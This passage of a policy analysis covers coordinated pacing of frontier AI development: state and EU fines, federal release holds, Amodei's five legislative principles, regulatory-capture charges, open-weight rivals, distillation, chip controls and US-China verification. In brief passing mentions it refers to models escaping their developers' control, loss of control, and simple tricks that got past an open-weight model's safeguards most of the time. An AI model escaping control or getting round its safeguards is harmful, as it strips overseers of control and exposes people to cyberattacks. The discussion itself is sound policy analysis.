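| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | About two hours, at the higher rate |
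| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About six weeks |

California and New York can probably make companies publish reports and disclose incidents, since complying costs them little and breaking the law would embarrass them. The two states' fines are far too small to make a company delay a profitable model. The European Union's fines might be large enough, but the European Commission gained the power to impose them only in August 2026.

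All these laws also rely heavily on thresholds that the companies choose. A developer in California can still weaken its framework if it explains why, as it could under the Seoul commitments. California's law makes it riskier for a developer to break a promise quietly, but doesn't require it to promise much.

An early dispute in California was over the wording of one of these promises. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now a court might have to decide what the framework means.

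### When the government holds back a model

The federal government has used much stronger powers, but with fewer rules. An executive order of June 2026 called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing system. Yet the Commerce Department's export-control order kept Anthropic's two best models off the market from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, and ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria".

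A common waiting period could help developers escape the trap, because a month's delay hurts a company much less when its rivals have to wait too. It would also give the government time to find dangers that a hurried company had missed. But a voluntary arrangement doesn't guarantee that every rival will wait, and a developer can't tell what it must do to get its model released.

Unpredictable enforcement is a poor deterrent. In the six-developer example, suppose the government penalises half of the developers that race but also 40 percent of those that show restraint. Restraint then lowers the chance of a penalty by only 10 percentage points, so the penalty must be more than 30 points to outweigh the 3 points gained by racing. If the government penalised both groups equally often, no penalty would be large enough. Publishing the enforcement criteria would therefore make the same powers more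 effective. As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, summarises them in detail.

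The first would require developers to assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, since even an unreleased model can be stolen or behave dangerously. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a training run or a release, but only through a defined process, which would replace the kind of unexplained intervention Anthropic experienced in June. The third would require embedded evaluators at every laboratory.

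The fourth is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A fixed wait between models matters more as AI speeds up development. Suppose a developer needs 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 150 days and reduce output from about four new models a year to between two and three. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the developer could build twelve models a year without the wait but only four with it. Even if building a model took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so Anthropic's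 own limit would do little to restrain very rapid progress. Any such rule must also define a new model carefully, or developers could improve an existing model through small updates that never trigger the wait.

The fifth principle is to limit the pace of progress more generally. In September, Amodei considered either restricting the computing power that companies use to improve their models or blocking models that reach a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the second approach because it rewards developers for making models safer. However, this approach requires an agency that can measure both capabilities and safeguards well, which is harder than measuring computing power.

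These principles go well beyond the state laws, because an agency could stop a model before anyone had shown that disaster was imminent. They would also remove much of the antitrust problem, since developers would be following government rules instead of agreements with each other. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm. The cigarette law, by contrast, gave the industry one national rule in place of several possible ones.

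### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules that its smaller rivals might find harder to afford. If compliance costs $20 million a year, for example, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but more than 3 percent for one that earns $600 million.

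Lawfare notes that Amodei has long argued that the rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier, and California's revenue threshold does this. Such an exemption helps start-ups that make modest products more than those that want to catch up with Anthropic, because the latter would face the full burden just as they became serious rivals. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by paying for the testing or by phasing in duties as a company grows.

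Anthropic's lobbying gave its critics a better argument. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws.

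The draft would allow laboratories to pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Gujarat's experience suggests that this safeguard is too weak, because a laboratory could still choose a lenient evaluator.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He added that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to have been turned into policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,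 accepted that a draft bill doesn't have to contain everything a company wants, but thought this one was a very bad starting point for negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

The November principles are much stronger than the draft. A legal limit on AI that improves AI would restrain the leading companies most, since they have the best models for their research. That is hard to reconcile with a simple attempt to hold back weaker rivals. But a company commits itself to less in an essay than in a bill, and Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of what it will accept.

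OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan described how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure dangerous capabilities, set thresholds or assess models. If Congress adopted the plan in that form, federal law could override state rules long before a working federal system replaced them.

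Karpf objects more broadly to letting AI companies design their own regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals consistently favour Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. He argues that evaluators invited by Anthropic have no government power behind them and may hope to be hired by the company, which advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.

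Karpf wrote this in September, when Anthropic was offering to admit evaluators voluntarily. Amodei's November plan answers part of the objection by requiring evaluators by law and giving the government power to act on what they find. It doesn't settle who would pay them or stop them from taking jobs at the companies they had evaluated. A public salary close to the industry's and a waiting period before they could join a laboratory would help, though both would make it harder to recruit them.

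A rule that benefits its author deserves close examination, but the benefit alone isn't enough reason to reject it. Some rules that restrain every developer will suit the most careful ones, and a law that no company could accept probably wouldn't pass. Lawmakers can take a company's technical advice and still set the thresholds and penalties and choose the evaluators themselves.

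## Developers and countries outside the agreement

A federal law could bind every developer in the United States, but not Moonshot or Zhipu in China. No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In the six-developer example, the agreement survived a seventh developer that never restrained itself, because it only shared the benefit. A real outsider also competes with the members. If it takes customers worth 4 points from each developer that holds back, full restraint is worth 3 points to each member instead of 7, so all six still prefer the agreement to a race. But a member that quits alone now gains 7 points instead of 3, so the fine that keeps it in has to more than double.

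An outsider can end a developer's pledge even without taking its customers. Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay once one rival with a highly capable model, anywhere in the world, can't show that it has contained the risk.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Within five months, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants strict export controls on China, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the research group Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before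 the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's restraint still helped, because defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

### How much room the leaders have

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the gap was 52 days when the model first went on sale.

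Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of four months in general capabilities as of May and six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that one of those models, GLM-5.2, was further behind in general capabilities than in cybersecurity. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

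Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days between models. A 90-day wait would be three days shorter than Raschka's latest gap, but longer than the gap on 4 November. Developers would have to wait again after each big improvement. If outsiders kept going and every wait shortened the leaders' lead by its full length, a lead of six and a half months would cover three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits.

The actual delay should be shorter, because a developer can do other research while it waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled such a wait from January 2027, on the generous assumption that it covered every small improvement. The wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Only the first delay fits within a three-month lead, though each figure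 is the middle of a very wide range. Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead.

Public models are an imperfect guide here because Amodei's wait concerns what developers do with their models internally. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the leader finishes each model three months before releasing it and the outsider finishes only one month before, a public gap of three months means a real gap of five. If the outsider holds its models back longer than the leader does, the real gap is smaller than the public one. Anthropic's pause on releases makes the public figures even less reliable, since an outsider could now match Anthropic's public models while Anthropic's unreleased models keep improving.

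### Learning from the leaders

Outsiders may not be able to keep up their pace if the leaders slow down, because some may rely on the leaders' models. A developer can build a strong model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

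Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

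The available evidence is closer to the second view. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from the gap in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer use several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Copying answers can't fully replace having a model learn by trial and error. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* likewise credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and argues that distillation mainly makes the last part of the gap cheaper to close.

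How long a lead lasts during a slowdown depends heavily on how much of outsiders' progress relies on the leaders. Let k be that share, and let s be the leaders' speed during the slowdown as a fraction of their full speed. If outsiders used to match the leaders' full speed, they now move at 1 − k + ks, so the gap closes at a rate of (1 − k)(1 − s). The table shows how long a lead would last if the leaders worked at half speed.

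| Share of outsiders' progress that depends on the leaders | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6.5-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 13 months |
| Half | 12 months | 26 months |
| Four-fifths | 30 months | 65 months |

Nobody knows the true share, and it probably changes as outsiders catch up, because a model has less to learn from a teacher that is only slightly better. Distillation alone can't take an outsider past the leaders, though Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake them by other means.

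The kind of slowdown also matters. If a developer sells its new model during the wait that Amodei proposes, outsiders can train on the model's answers while the developer's researchers aren't allowed to use it to develop the next one. Delaying the release instead prevents outsiders from training on those answers, but lets the developer continue its research.

### Chips, models and customers

Chips give the United States its strongest leverage over Chinese developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Epoch AI doubted in April that the gap would narrow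 much within two or three years. It was less sure about the longer run, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them through the cloud and eventually make better ones.

A longer lead gives American developers more room to slow down, but it doesn't give China a reason to do the same. In the September essay that proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing called this a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A penalty encourages restraint only if showing restraint ends the penalty. Countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining, but Amodei wants to keep export controls in place even while the two governments negotiate.

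The United States could instead offer to relax its chip export controls in return for limits it can verify. But it couldn't take the chips back if China later broke the agreement. It could reduce that risk by allowing sales only in small batches, and only for sites that inspectors can visit.

Developers can also deny outsiders access to their models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever those companies are located, and Chhabra testified that no other frontier developer had gone that far. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop state-backed distillation.

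Pressure from customers is weaker, because many of them want what the outsiders sell. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on an independent index, compared with 58 for Opus. Mozilla's chief technology officer says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. These customers are leaving over price, so they would probably leave whether or not the leaders slowed down. Governments could refuse to buy from a developer that rejects an agreed limit, but a private company can run a downloaded model without telling anyone.

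Some outsiders are easier to regulate. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which didn't sign the White House Accord, but an American law could still bind Amazon.

### What the summits produced

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no limit on AI development. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting left questions including competition over technology unresolved.

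The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

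The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. A government that learns how its rival lost control of a model may become less confident in its own developers' precautions, which would make mutual restraint easier. But neither government has yet promised to give anything up, so it's unclear from the talks whether either would.

### What inspectors could check across borders

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the tools for coordinating a slowdown don't exist yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some parts of a slowdown would be much easier to check than others.

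Large computing sites are the easiest to detect. If a chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment such a site needs, and the many months of construction. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could also compare the number sold with the number installed. A country that wanted to cheat could split the chips among fifty buildings, each drawing less than 3 megawatts, though connecting them well enough to train one large model would be difficult.

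The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run AI agents that do research, so seeing a site doesn't reveal which of these is happening there. To find out, inspectors would need usage records or monitoring devices on the chips, and each country would worry that the other might use these to steal secrets or might tamper with them.

Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to verify abroad because it depends on how a company uses its own model. An embedded evaluator might notice a violation at OpenAI, but Beijing seems very unlikely to admit American evaluators to DeepSeek, or Washington to admit Chinese ones to OpenAI. Better algorithms are even harder to detect because a new training method can fit in a short file or a researcher's head. A method that doubles efficiency would let the chips that inspectors have already counted do twice as much.

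Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would probably be easier to check than each model's safeguards. The cap would have to tighten as algorithms improved. In *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and many co-authors, the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other, according to Lawfare. That would solve much of the verification problem, but it could also show the trailing country how to catch up.

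### Does China make restraint pointless?

Many American policymakers and laboratories fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Amodei shares this fear. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

When the lead is only a few months, the fear of being overtaken is a reasonable objection to stopping alone for years, but a poor one to precautions that delay development by a few weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people were proposing would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power.

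Others think an agreement is feasible because only a few developers matter and all of them need enormous numbers of chips. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's June proposal for a joint pause would require both the United States and China to take part. If each government can control its own developers, the game has two players instead of many, and if it is a stag hunt, cooperation then requires much less trust.

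Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The offer could not stay open for long, because each month of pausing could use up a month of the American lead.

China may also see a freeze as a way to keep it in second place. Amodei says pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead, which is a good argument for American officials but unlikely to persuade Chinese ones. Japan left the naval treaties over a similar grievance. To avoid a similar outcome, the United States might have to offer China chips, or limits that let China catch up first and then apply equally to both countries. The offer of chips will be worth less once China can make enough good ones of its own.
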